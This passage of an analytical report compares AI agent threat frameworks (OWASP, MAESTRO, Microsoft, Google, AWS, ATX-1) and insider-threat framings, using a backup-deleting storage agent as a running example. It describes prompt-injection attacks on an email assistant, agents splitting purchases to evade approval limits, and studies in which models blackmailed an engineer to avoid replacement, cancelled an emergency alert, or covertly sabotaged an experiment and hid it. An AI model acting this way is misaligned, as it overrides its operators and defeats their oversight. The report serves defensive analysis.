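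Suppose the storage agent mistakenly labels the backups as duplicates, and agents at five other sites copy its labels and delete their own backups. Those five agents did their jobs correctly with bad information. Snyk distinguishes this kind of cascade, which spreads "correct execution of bad data", from a rogue agent (ASI10), which spreads a changed interpretation of the task. The distinction holds as long as the other agents treat what they receive as data. If they also adopt the first agent's interpretation of the task, as with the infectious backdoor in T13, the incident is a cascade of rogue behaviour and needs both codes.

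ASI08 resembles T5 in the earlier guide, "cascading hallucination attacks". T5's name refers to attacks, and all four of its scenarios involve an attacker, such as one who plants a false treatment guideline in a medical assistant. But in the guide's introduction to the subject, the same process occurs without an attacker when an agent mistakes a suspicious financial transaction for a legitimate one, and other agents accept its judgement and act on it. "Failures" therefore describes both cases more accurately than "attacks".

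ASI08 also avoids the problem with ASI10's definition. Both entries cover what happens after something has started an incident, but descriptions of ASI08 use "fault" or "defect", which do not suggest who or what was responsible. OWASP could have described rogue agents just as neutrally, for example as agents that act harmfully outside their intended function, whatever the reason.

ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation, is about people who trust an agent too readily. Like ASI10, it raises the question of who or what the threat actor is. Palo Alto Networks says attackers exploit this trust, using deception, emotional manipulation or false explanations to get people to approve harmful actions. This agrees with T15, "human manipulation", in the earlier guide. One of T15's two scenarios closely resembles the ATLAS case in which Microsoft 365 Copilot gives a user the attacker's bank details.

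Other descriptions present the agent as the manipulator. The launch post describes confident, polished explanations that mislead operators into approving harmful actions, without mentioning an attacker. SC Media reports OWASP's warning that agents can manipulate people as effectively as people manipulate machines by drawing on authority bias, the tendency to defer to someone who seems to know best. Auth0 and TechRepublic don't say who does the exploiting.

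The cost-cutting agent could easily fall under ASI09 too. Suppose the storage service requires a person's approval, and the agent asks to "remove redundant copies" without mentioning that these are the only backups. The operator approves. The approval record would contain the same phrase whatever the reason for it, but the classification depends on that reason. If an attacker dictated the phrase, the agent is a tool, and every description of ASI09 fits. If the agent chose the phrase because it was likely to win approval, the agent is an actor, and Palo Alto Networks' description does not apply. If the agent believed the copies were redundant, it made a mistake and the operator trusted it too much.

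### Later OWASP publications

OWASP has published more guidance on agents since the Top 10 appeared, but has announced no change to the entry on rogue agents. *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide for builders and defenders released on 10 November 2026, covers subjects such as secure architecture, access control, runtime protection and supply chain security. OWASP does not mention any revision of the Top 10 in its description of the guide.

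Late that month, OWASP's page for the agentic list still showed the December 2025 edition, which defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised" (OWASP, 2025).

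## Threat models from cloud-security bodies and cloud providers

OWASP's entry on rogue agents describes a kind of behaviour but doesn't specify which part of a system to examine. Ten months earlier, in February 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association for cloud security, had published a threat model organised by parts of the system. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), a signed post on the Alliance's blog, presented the model under the name MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome). Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) also published frameworks in 2025, which classify failures, actions and degrees of autonomy.

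### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang reviews six older methods of threat modelling and finds none of them sufficient for AI agents. The best known is STRIDE, a Microsoft method that sorts threats into six categories, such as tampering and denial of service. He considers it a solid starting point but says it does not model autonomous behaviour well. The gaps he lists in the older methods include four problems that can arise without an attacker: agents may behave unpredictably, have goals that differ from their intended purpose, secretly coordinate, or cause unplanned damage by competing for resources.

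MAESTRO divides an agentic system into seven layers. The last column applies them to the company whose storage agent deletes its backups.

| Layer | Contents | Example of a threat | In the backup example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The AI model itself | A hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour | The language model behind the agent |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and retrieval systems | Malicious content in a retrieval system | The documents the agent reads |
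| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | A tampered code library | The code that connects the model to the delete command |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | Theft of computing power | The cloud account and the stored backups |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | False data in the monitoring system | Logs and alerts |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across all the other layers, including AI security tools | An attacker takes over an AI security tool | The rules on who may delete what |
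| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications and marketplaces where agents meet users and other agents | An impostor posing as a legitimate agent | Employees' requests and any other agents |

An analyst works through the system in six steps:

1. Divide the system into components by layer, and write down each agent's capabilities, goals and interactions.
2. Go through the threats listed for each layer and adapt them to the system.
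3. Look for threats that cross from one layer to another.
4. Rate each threat by likelihood and impact, and rank the results.
5. Plan mitigations for the threats that rank highest.
6. Put the mitigations in place, keep monitoring, and update the model as the system changes.

The search across layers can reveal an attack route that is not visible in any single layer. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure (Layer 4) and reaches a running agent. From there the attacker puts malicious data into the agent's data store (Layer 2), and the next model update incorporates it (Layer 1).

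### Entries in which the agent does the harm

The seven layers contain 50 threats, and five more span several layers. Most entries describe something an attacker does to an agent or through one. In eight entries, the agent's own goals or behaviour can cause harm.

| Entry | Layer | What the agent does | Role under the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised agents | 7 | Poses as a legitimate service in order to do harm | Tool of whoever designed it |
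| Repudiation | 7 | Denies actions it performed | Depends on why it denies them |
| Regulatory non-compliance by AI security agents | 6 | Breaks privacy or other rules because of poor configuration or training | Fault |
| Bias in AI security agents | 6 | Leaves some systems less well protected | Fault |
| Evasion of detection | 5 | Disguises its behaviour to avoid alerts | Tool of whoever designed it |
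| Framework evasion | 3 | Gets round the framework's security controls | Tool of whoever designed it |
| Privilege escalation | Several | Gains rights in one layer and uses them in another | Actor, if the agent seeks the rights for its own task |
| Goal misalignment cascades | Several | Passes a misaligned goal on to other agents | Depends on what caused the misalignment |

Huang describes the evasive agents in Layers 3 and 5 as "designed" to evade, which implies that someone built them for that purpose. An agent might also learn to avoid alerts because they interrupt its work. The wording excludes this case, although a monitoring team would see much the same behaviour in both. The definition of privilege escalation is broader, since it names "an agent or attacker" as the party that gains the rights.

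Misalignment appears by name only in the last entry, which gives data poisoning as an example of a cause. Huang's earlier illustration of a misaligned goal is a corrupted trading agent that maximises losses. Neither example describes an agent that was misaligned from the start, although they don't exclude that case. Huang criticised the older methods for neglecting unpredictability, secret coordination and harmful competition, but he gives none of these its own entry. He also gives a threat scenario for each of eight common agent designs, and every scenario has an attacker.

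### Where the cost-cutting deletion appears

The poisoned model in version (a) of the backup example belongs in Layer 1 as data poisoning during training. The planted instruction (b) enters through Layer 2 if the agent found the document in a store it searches. The Layer 7 entry on goal manipulation describes the instruction's effect. The misread request (c) has no close match, though the Layer 7 entry on inaccurate descriptions of an agent's capabilities would apply if the company had told its staff that the agent could recognise backups.

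The cost-cutting (d) becomes visible in the first step, when the analyst writes down that the agent's goal is a smaller storage bill and that it can delete files. Someone who reads those two lines together might foresee the deletion. The lists of threats in the second step offer little help. Tool misuse in Layer 7 sounds like a match, but its definition requires that somebody manipulate the agent.

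The nearest entry is goal misalignment cascades, in the third step. A storage agent working alone has a misaligned goal but no other agent to pass it to. The entry would fit better if the storage agent reported its savings to a purchasing agent, which then cancelled the contract for off-site backups to save money too.

It makes sense to place version (d) between the layers because the loss comes from the model's reasoning, the goal and tools its developers gave it, and an account with the right to delete, none of which is defective on its own. But if a company assigns each layer to a different team, no team may feel responsible for a threat between layers.

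MAESTRO's mitigations suit version (d) better than its threats do. Huang recommends monitoring for unsafe behaviour while an agent runs, which could catch the deletion whatever its cause. He also recommends formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, to ensure that its goals are aligned. That would be harder here because the proof needs an exact statement of what the operator wants, which the company lacked when it asked for savings without mentioning the backups.

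### MAESTRO in use

OWASP adopted MAESTRO for systems with several agents in its *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), which uses the seven layers to organise threats from OWASP's own agentic guide. The agentic guide has an entry for misaligned and deceptive behaviour without an attacker (T7), which MAESTRO's layers lack, but the layers help the analyst locate the problem. For the cost-cutting agent, an analyst could record T7 in Layer 1, where the model reasons, or in Layer 3, where developers set the goal. The choice affects the remedy, because the company might replace the model if the problem is in Layer 1 but rewrite the instructions if it is in Layer 3.

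A published application of MAESTRO found only weaknesses that attackers could exploit. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes TITO, a free program that reads an agent's source code and assigns the threats it finds to MAESTRO's layers. Leath and Huang ran it on a representative AI assistant that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO identified 24 assets, 169 data flows between them and nine threats in about three seconds.

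The most serious finding was an exposed access key, which an ordinary scanner would also have caught. A more interesting finding was an attack route through several layers. User text reached the model unchecked (Layer 1), the model's output determined which tools to call (Layer 3), and the tools acted on the server and the database (Layer 4). A successful prompt injection would therefore let an attacker do almost everything the assistant could. The injection could also persist, because the assistant stored its conversations in long-term memory.

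None of the findings Leath and Huang describe concerns the assistant's goal. This is partly because TITO examines code, mainly in Layers 1 to 3, and an operator may type in a goal such as "reduce the storage bill" long after the code is finished. Leath and Huang say that covering the other four layers will require information from running systems. They also wrote in February 2026 that the Alliance was developing MAESTRO further based on feedback from its users.

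### Microsoft's safety and security failures

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, published its taxonomy of the ways AI agents can fail. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) explains that the team began with failures from its own tests, reviewed them with other groups in the company and then interviewed outside practitioners. The red team had earlier helped start MITRE ATLAS, which developed from a matrix that Microsoft produced with MITRE and 11 other organisations in 2020.

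The taxonomy classifies failures as security or safety failures, and as novel or existing. Security failures compromise the agentic system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, whereas safety failures typically harm users or society, for example by giving one group worse service. Novel failures occur only in agentic systems, while existing failures also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the full whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes 27 failure modes and illustrates each with at least one scenario. The last column below counts the failure modes whose scenarios involve an attacker or a dishonest employee.

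| Group | Failure modes | Example | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel security | 6 | Someone adds a malicious agent to the system | 6 |
| Existing security | 10 | Someone plants instructions in an agent's memory | 8 |
| Novel safety | 4 | An agent puts its objective ahead of people's safety | 0 |
| Existing safety | 7 | An agent misinterprets an instruction | 0 |

In these scenarios, the division seems to depend more on whether somebody attacks the system than on the kind of damage. One safety scenario closely resembles version (d). An agent adding entries to a database deletes all the existing ones to make room when storage runs short. Bryan and colleagues count this as a novel safety failure, in which the agent prioritizes its objective over the safety of users or other systems. But users have lost access to their data, which sounds like a security failure by the whitepaper's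 definition, unless the database counts as outside the agentic system.

Another scenario resembles version (c). A user discussing one record in a table asks an agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. The taxonomy gives this its own entry, misinterpretation of instructions, and so separates the two deletions that OWASP groups under excessive agency. Both are in the safety half of the taxonomy, however, so a security team that reads only the security half will miss them.

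Excessive agency is one of the two security failures whose scenarios have no attacker. In its scenario, a manager asks an agent for advice on helping an underperforming employee. The agent, which has access to every function of the personnel system, decides that dismissal is the best solution and dismisses the employee without asking. The agent is arguably an actor here, since it chose dismissal to solve the manager's problem, but Bryan and colleagues attribute the failure to insufficient scoping and direction.

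The taxonomy treats misalignment as an effect of failures, not as a failure mode of its own. Misalignment can result from flawed data or models, or from an attack. The taxonomy lists it as a possible effect of all six novel security failures but of none of the novel safety failures. For the agent that empties its database, the listed effects are harm to users and loss of their trust. A reader who searches the novel failures for misalignment will therefore find attacks but miss this agent, which made its harmful choice without an attacker.

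The whitepaper's one experiment also concerns an attack. Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant with a memory and sent it an email containing an instruction to forward correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. At first the attack succeeded in four out of ten cases and failed in the other six because the assistant hadn't checked its memory before replying. When the researchers told it to search its memory before answering any email, the success rate rose above 80%. The test was small, but it shows how an instruction meant to make an agent more thorough can also make it easier to exploit. The assistant was a target when the email altered its memory and a tool when it forwarded the messages. The whitepaper has no comparable test of the database agent, so it gives version (d) a category but no evidence of how often agents behave that way.

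Version 2.0 followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) announces seven new failure modes, based on 12 months of red-team exercises against deployed agents:

- compromise of the plugins, prompt templates and other components an agent relies on
- goal hijacking, in which instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent
- agents that claim false identities or permissions to gain more rights
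- deceptive images or screen elements aimed at agents that operate a graphical interface
- information introduced early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning
- abuse of the Model Context Protocol and similar standards for connecting tools
- disclosure of how an agent works, which helps an attacker plan the next step

As Microsoft describes them, all seven are attacks or help an attacker. This may reflect the reliance on red-team evidence as much as the danger itself. A red team plays the attacker, so its exercises show what an attacker can achieve, but much less about what an agent would do if left alone with a badly worded goal.

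Some of the new advice would still help with version (d). The red team succeeded most consistently in bypassing human approval, sometimes by wearing people down with requests. Microsoft now recommends writing approval requests from the commands an agent is about to issue instead of from the agent's description. An operator would then see that the agent was about to delete the backups, even if the agent had called them redundant copies. Microsoft also recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

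### Google's rogue actions

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) names the disclosure of sensitive data and "rogue actions" as the two main risks. Rogue actions are unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviours. Unlike OWASP, which applies "rogue" to an agent, Google applies it to an action, so a single deletion can be rogue even if the agent behaves well before and afterwards.

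A rogue action may begin with prompt injection, or it may occur without malicious input, because of what Díaz and colleagues call misalignment or misinterpretation. Their examples all involve misinterpretation. An agent asked to email Mike about a project picks the wrong Mike, or an agent misunderstands a website button and buys something by accident. Both are faults under the test for target, tool and actor. The definition would also include an agent that understands its request and chooses a harmful way to fulfil it, but none of the examples shows this.

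All four backup deletions count as rogue actions, and the term does not distinguish between an agent that was a target, a tool or an actor. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for companies that use agents, defines a rogue action more narrowly as an operation not aligned with the user's intent. For version (d), an assessor would have to look beyond the operator's words, because the deletion did reduce the bill. The narrower definition also excludes an attacker's own agent, which does what its user intends.

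Díaz and colleagues base their defences on the principles that agents need clearly identified human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. They extend the older rule of least privilege by fitting an agent's permissions to its current task. For instance, an agent helping with creative writing would temporarily lose the ability to delete files.

A program outside the model, called a policy engine, checks each action before the agent can carry it out. It might block purchases above $500 and require the user's confirmation for those between $100 and $500. Its rules are predictable and easy to test, but they may block a legitimate action or allow a harmful one that their author didn't foresee. Google therefore adds defences that use AI models, such as a model that estimates whether an agent's plan will lead to a bad outcome. These defences can consider more context but cannot guarantee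 a result.

In version (d), a policy engine could stop the agent from deleting the backups, since Díaz and colleagues list deleting large amounts of data among the actions that need explicit confirmation. If the agent then tried a less obvious way to save money, such as moving the only backups to a cheaper service that loses data more often, there might be no rule against it. A model reviewing the plan would be more likely to detect the problem, but it could also miss it.

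Google DeepMind, another part of the company, went further in June 2026. Its new plan for controlling agents assumes, for security purposes, that a powerful agent could be misaligned and try to evade oversight, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026).

### AWS's scopes of agency

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which AWS published in November 2025, classifies systems by their agency and autonomy, before anything has gone wrong. It defines agency as the range of actions a system is permitted and able to take, and autonomy as the degree to which it decides and acts without human intervention. OWASP's "excessive agency" combines the two. In AWS's terms, OWASP's excessive functionality and excessive permissions would be too much agency, and unapproved high-impact actions would be too much autonomy.

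There are four scopes, which AWS illustrates with an agent that arranges meetings.

| Scope | Agency and autonomy | What the meeting agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | None | Finds free times, and a person makes the booking |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Limited | Proposes a time and sends the invitation once a person approves |
| 3. Supervised agency | High | Books the best time on request, without further approval |
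| 4. Full agency | Full | Notices in the notes of one meeting that people agreed to another, and books it unasked |

AWS sets out controls for each scope in six areas: identity, data and memory, logging, the agent and its model, the limits of its agency, and the coordination of tools. The controls are more demanding in higher scopes. For instance, Scope 2 requires a record of each human approval, and Scope 3 also calls for a record of the agent's reasoning. AWS adds that people in the higher scopes approve fewer individual actions but spend more effort on auditing and designing controls, so their workload does not fall.

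AWS says that agency and autonomy can vary independently, but they rise together in the table. An agent that can change every system in a company but needs approval for each change has high agency and low autonomy. Its need for approval fits Scope 2, but its reach fits Scope 3 or 4. That combination may be common, because requiring approval is a natural precaution with a powerful agent. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, December 2025) proposed a version of the matrix with more dimensions. AWS's standing page on the framework, *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, has the original four scopes and six areas of control.

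The storage agent belongs in Scope 3 if an employee starts each task and in Scope 4 if the agent monitors the bill and acts unprompted. Its scope is the same whether it deletes the backups because of a poisoned model, a planted instruction, a misread request or a cost target. AWS recommends automatically reducing a system's autonomy, in every scope, when monitoring detects abnormal behaviour, which also doesn't require knowing the cause.

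The agent comes closest to being a threat actor in Scope 4. AWS's concerns there include an agent that disables human oversight or expands its capabilities without authorisation, and its recommendations include override mechanisms that the agent can't tamper with. AWS does not say why an agent might do these things; an attacker could have told it to, or it might have found that oversight slowed its work. The matrix introduces the danger only at the highest level, which suggests that it comes with full autonomy. But the cost-cutting agent needs only permission to delete files without approval, which Scope 3 already allows.

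### Leaving motive aside

The four frameworks differ in how much they record about the source of harm.

| Framework | What it classifies | Role of the AI system | How the cost-cutting deletion appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Threats, by layer | Usually target or tool, but an actor in a few possible cases | Partly under goal misalignment cascades, across layers |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Failures, by type and novelty | Usually target or tool in security failures; faulty or an actor in safety failures | As a novel safety failure |
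| Google's approach | Actions | Not specified | As a rogue action |
| AWS's matrix | Systems, by agency and autonomy | Not specified, though Scope 4 allows for an actor | As an event in a Scope 3 or 4 system |

Google and AWS avoid the question of motive because they can describe an action or a degree of autonomy without it. The main argument for this approach, which also supports OWASP's entry on excessive agency, is that the strongest controls work whatever the cause of the agent's behavior. AWS, for example, recommends fixed controls outside the agent that determine which tools it can use, what operations it can perform and what data it can reach.

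An agent's actions and autonomy are also much easier to establish than its motives. A company can find out what its agent did from the logs and how much autonomy it has from its settings, but the agent's explanation of why it chose a particular step may be wrong. Requiring a motive would leave many incidents unclassified or tempt investigators to guess. A company can also assign AWS's scopes while it is still deciding whether to deploy an agent.

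The drawback appears when someone has to predict what an agent will do next. Suppose a purchasing agent operates under Google's example limits and needs $480 worth of software, which would require confirmation as a single order. It makes six $80 purchases instead, none of which requires confirmation. If the supplier sells licences only one at a time, the purchases may be harmless. If the agent split the order because of instructions on a web page, an attacker is at work and may have planted other pages. If it split the order because confirmation would have delayed it, the company should expect it to look for ways around the next limit too. The policy engine could add up earlier purchases and catch all three cases, but the company still wouldn't know from the new rule which one it was dealing with.

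Rating "rogue actions" as a single risk also makes estimates of likelihood less reliable. The chance of a planted instruction depends on how much outside material an agent reads and who would gain from misleading it, while the chance of a harmful shortcut depends on how well the agent's target captures what the operator wants. An assessor who combines the two might conclude that an agent with no access to outside documents is safe and overlook the danger from its target.

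IBM's *Misaligned actions risk for AI* is a separate entry for agents that act against relevant human values, guidelines or policies. Its examples include applying a learned goal inappropriately in a new situation, using deceptive tactics to achieve a goal, and using an agent for purposes beyond its intended use. The last is a decision people make, so an analyst using the entry would still have to establish whether the unwanted goal came from the agent or from the person using it.

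## The agent as insider, and whether a threat actor needs intent

Google and AWS classify an agent's actions or autonomy without considering what the agent was trying to achieve. Several other publications since 2024 do consider this, and they name the AI system itself as a possible source of harm. Many compare it to an insider, a party that harms an organisation through access it legitimately holds. The storage agent has such access in all four versions of the backup example. It is harder to say whether the agent can have a motive and whether a threat actor needs one.

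### Coding the cause of a risk

Trend Micro's *Rogue AI*, part of a 2024 series, sorts misbehaving AI systems by how they came to misbehave. "Malicious" rogues are systems that attackers create to carry out attacks, "subverted" rogues are existing systems that attackers have made rogue, and "accidental" rogues do harm without an attacker. The company found no entry for misalignment in OWASP's LLM list of the time, and thought ATLAS and ATT&CK dealt only with subverted rogues. It regarded people as the main intentional cause of rogue AI, so most of its malicious rogues would count as tools under the target, tool and actor test.

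The causal scheme that Trend Micro preferred comes from the AI Risk Repository, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database of more than 700 risks. This reference would code the four deletions under the scheme's three categories as follows.

| Version | Who | Intent | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Poisoned model | Human | Intentional | Before deployment |
| (b) Planted instruction | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
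| (c) Misread request | Human or AI | Accidental | After deployment |
| (d) Cost-cutting | AI | Unclear | After deployment |

Three short answers largely separate the four cases. The intent column is the difficult one to fill in for version (d). The agent deleted the backups on purpose, to reduce the bill, but the company's loss was not part of its objective. An analyst who enters "intentional" seems to accuse the agent of malice, but entering "accidental" makes the case look like the misread request. The column would be clearer if it specified whether intent refers to the act or the harm.

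### Proposals that name the agent as the threat source

The AEGIS Initiative's *ATX-1* (2026) is a matrix of agent behaviour modelled on ATT&CK. It covers agents that do harm because they have more capability than authority. Capability is what an agent can do with its tools, and authority is what a particular person has allowed it to do for a particular purpose at a particular time. The storage agent in version (d) was capable of deleting the backups, but nobody had authorised it to.

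Each of ATX-1's ten tactics is a type of failure rather than an adversary's aim. They include exceeding authority, acting out of proportion to the task, exhausting resources and reporting unfinished work as finished. A technique therefore doesn't have to serve an adversary, which is the requirement that keeps the cost-cutting deletion out of ATLAS. One ATX-1 technique, "Irreversible Collateral Action", covers an agent that permanently deletes something when a reversible step would have met the objective. It fits version (d) if moving the backups to cheaper storage would have saved enough money.

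The newest tactic covers actions that a control system detects and permits without identifying their effect. AEGIS Initiative added it in March 2026, after testers attacked the organisation's own control software. The tactic could apply to a storage agent that gets round a ban on deleting backups by shortening their retention period.

Most of the matrix rests on *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks documenting 11 failure modes in live agents. AEGIS Initiative states that its subject involves no external adversary, but not all of its cases support this. Its main example is an email agent that deletes messages without authority. In the underlying case study, a user without the owner's permission had told the agent to delete them. If that user was pursuing an aim the owner had not authorised, the agent was that user's tool. Other techniques involve a document with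 hidden instructions or a prompt that falsely claims authority, and AEGIS Initiative links both to OWASP's entry on prompt injection. A company using the matrix to count agents that acted for themselves would therefore also count some that were hijacked.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, are more cautious about naming the agent as the attacker. They define AI attacks on host infrastructure as those in which an AI system attacks the computers it runs on "at the direction of an attacker", who may be a person or another AI system, which makes the AI system mainly a tool. In a note, they add that most of the work of modelling these attacks would also help if a model attacked without direction. Their agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked this modelling fifth for cost-effectiveness.

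Gekker and colleagues' evidence goes beyond their definition. They cite research in which agents with harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities and disabled security defences when they met obstacles. This could happen without malicious instructions, for example when operators told the agents to be creative and make sure they finished the task. Such an agent is an actor under the test. Some contributors work for companies that sell security testing or tools for overseeing agents, which gives them a financial interest in the agenda. They disclose this, and RAND, the research institute where several of them work, put the paper through independent review.

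The most explicit proposal is in Chu's (2026) *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers 116 papers. Chu defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that acts against human intent because training gave it a subtly wrong goal, with no external adversary involved. Chu argues that taxonomies organised by type of attack misclassify this threat.

The agentic insider also fits poorly into Chu's own scheme, which describes each attack by the adversary's position, knowledge, goal and persistence. For the agentic insider, Chu gives the position as "None" and the knowledge as not applicable. The survey also lists six classes of actor whose betrayal a system may have to withstand: developers, operators, users, peer agents, suppliers and the environment. The list omits the agent under protection. Adding it as a seventh class would be a small change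 and would give the insider threat an actor.

### How far the insider analogy holds

Other publications use the same comparison. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists "synthetic insider threats" among the risks specific to agentic AI. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison to the US government. It reduces insider risk to two elements, authorised access and a damaging action, and concludes that the risk from an AI model can be "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from a human. That conclusion needs testing against each feature of a human insider.

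The analogy between an AI agent and a human insider is strongest on legitimate access. An agent needs access to do its job, just as an employee does, so an organisation cannot remove the risk by keeping the agent out. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on classified US military networks and that the military's GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users.

US guidance also counts a "special understanding" of an organisation as a form of access. An agent that searches a company's documents may learn in minutes where the important files are, while a new employee could take weeks. But the agent's knowledge has gaps that an employee's does not. Gekker and colleagues point out that an agent can't follow someone through a secure door or read a password in a paper notebook without human help.

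**Motive.** An employee may steal for money or out of resentment, and a colleague may notice the debts or the anger. An agent gives no such signs. Chu compares it to an employee who has sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals and seems loyal until an unusual situation exposes the difference. The comparison fits the cost-cutting agent well, because that agent had an objective but no grievance.

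*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) tests the comparison against guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. It describes a scheming AI, one that secretly works against its overseers, as "somewhat analogous" to a human insider. It notes that the risks from scheming may never materialise if the agent has no motivation. It also warns against looking for the cause in the AI alone, because people and an AI system may do harm together, knowingly or not, or an outsider may manipulate the system.

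The analogy between an AI agent and a human insider is weakest on deterrence. An employee tempted to sell data risks losing their job and perhaps going to prison. An agent has no salary or career, and no court can imprison it. Developers can train a model to be less likely to take a forbidden step, but training changes its behaviour in advance rather than deterring it with a threat.

A company with 50 storage administrators may have one who is corrupt, but if it replaces them with 50 copies of one agent, all 50 may delete backups under the same conditions. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), a plan for controlling AI agents inside a company, estimates that fewer than 0.1% of human employees are insider threats, but says that close to 100% of internally deployed agents could be. Copies also weaken the safeguard of requiring a second person's approval. Gekker and colleagues argue that agents trained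 on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes, so a second storage agent may approve the deletion for the same reason the first one proposed it.

The phrase "functionally indistinguishable" therefore describes the damage an agent can do better than it describes the ways of preventing that damage. It also doesn't yet match official policy, since Pistillo and colleagues found that most US insider programmes define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", and so may not cover a harmful agent.

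### The agentic misalignment study

Evidence that models might behave like disloyal insiders comes mainly from simulations. In the best-known study, published in June 2025, Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional workplaces where they could act on their own and faced a dilemma. In one scenario, a model about to be taken offline and replaced could threaten to expose an engineer's affair to prevent this.

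Fortune (2025) reported how often some of the models resorted to blackmail.

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

In a deliberately extreme variation, a model could let a company executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. A model that chose blackmail was an actor under the target, tool and actor test, because no outside party wanted the threat made and the model selected it as a means. The result also bears on deterrence, because the prospect of replacement, perhaps the closest thing an agent faces to dismissal, led to the harmful act in this scenario.

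An obvious objection is that these scenarios do not resemble real workplaces. According to Fortune, Anthropic called the experiment with the emergency alert "extremely contrived", and the blackmail scenario can be criticised on similar grounds. A model that blackmails an engineer in a story that offers blackmail as the way out may never do so in an ordinary company. The rates show that the models could choose such actions, but they do not measure how often deployed agents would. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) extends the criticism to scheming research in general, comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. It criticises the reliance on anecdotes and the room for motivated reasoning, in which researchers see what they hope or fear to see. It does not claim that scheming is impossible, and it credits some existing work with good practice.

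Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the same test. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came largely from the model's initial training on text, and that the later safety training, which was mostly chat without tools, failed to discourage it.

A perfect score on a well-known test may mean only that a model has learned that test. Anthropic found that training on scenarios very similar to the test could reduce blackmail without improving behaviour in a separate assessment. Training that explained the reasons for good conduct carried over better to other situations. For example, training a model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas also reduced misbehaviour when the model faced one itself. Anthropic still says its methods cannot rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

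### Newer models, new scenarios

In a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other kinds of harm in newer models by reviewing what agents did in simulated deployments. In one scenario, an agent works in an AI laboratory that is about to run an experiment the agent has objected to. The agent can carry out the work, refuse, or interfere. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

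Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 was the only other model to interfere covertly, and it did so in one run. Most of the remaining ten models sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission, but they told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in two.

Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking. They searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low rate may mean only that they had not found a version that would make it fail. The scenario was still fictional, but it is more ordinary for an agent to have access to a laboratory's code than to have evidence of an affair.

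The study separates "harmful compliance", where a model carries out a user's harmful request, from "agentic misalignment", where it pursues a motivation of its own against instructions. The model is roughly a tool in the first case and an actor in the second. GPT-5.5 took both roles in a scenario where the founder of a failing start-up wanted to hide a payment to himself from his investors. In one run, it helped him by removing the payment from a company record. In another, it passed information to a lawyer and warned the investors, even though he had told it to stop.

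That second run shows that an agent can be a threat actor in this sense without acting badly, since the investors would have welcomed the warning. An insider programme deals with harm to the organisation, and Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing by AI models among the behaviours that could create insider risk. Anyone who calls an agent a threat actor therefore has to say whom it threatens.

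### Can testing detect an agentic insider?

Chu concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat because, "by definition", the agent behaves correctly under evaluation and diverges only in use. This follows only because the definition already includes it. Suppose a company tests its cost-cutting agent on a copy of its storage system and sees it delete the copied backups. Under Chu's definition, this agent is not an insider threat because it misbehaved in the test, but an identical agent at a company that skipped the test might still count as one.

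If the term instead means an agent with a subtly wrong goal, whether tests can detect it is an empirical question. The blackmail study suggests that they sometimes can, since it revealed harmful choices in a simulation. But models may recognise a test and behave differently. In the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation, more often than any other model. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Suspecting a test evidently did not make it behave well, though Lynch and colleagues consider the numbers too small to show much. They also cannot rule out that the model misbehaved because it took the scenario for a test.

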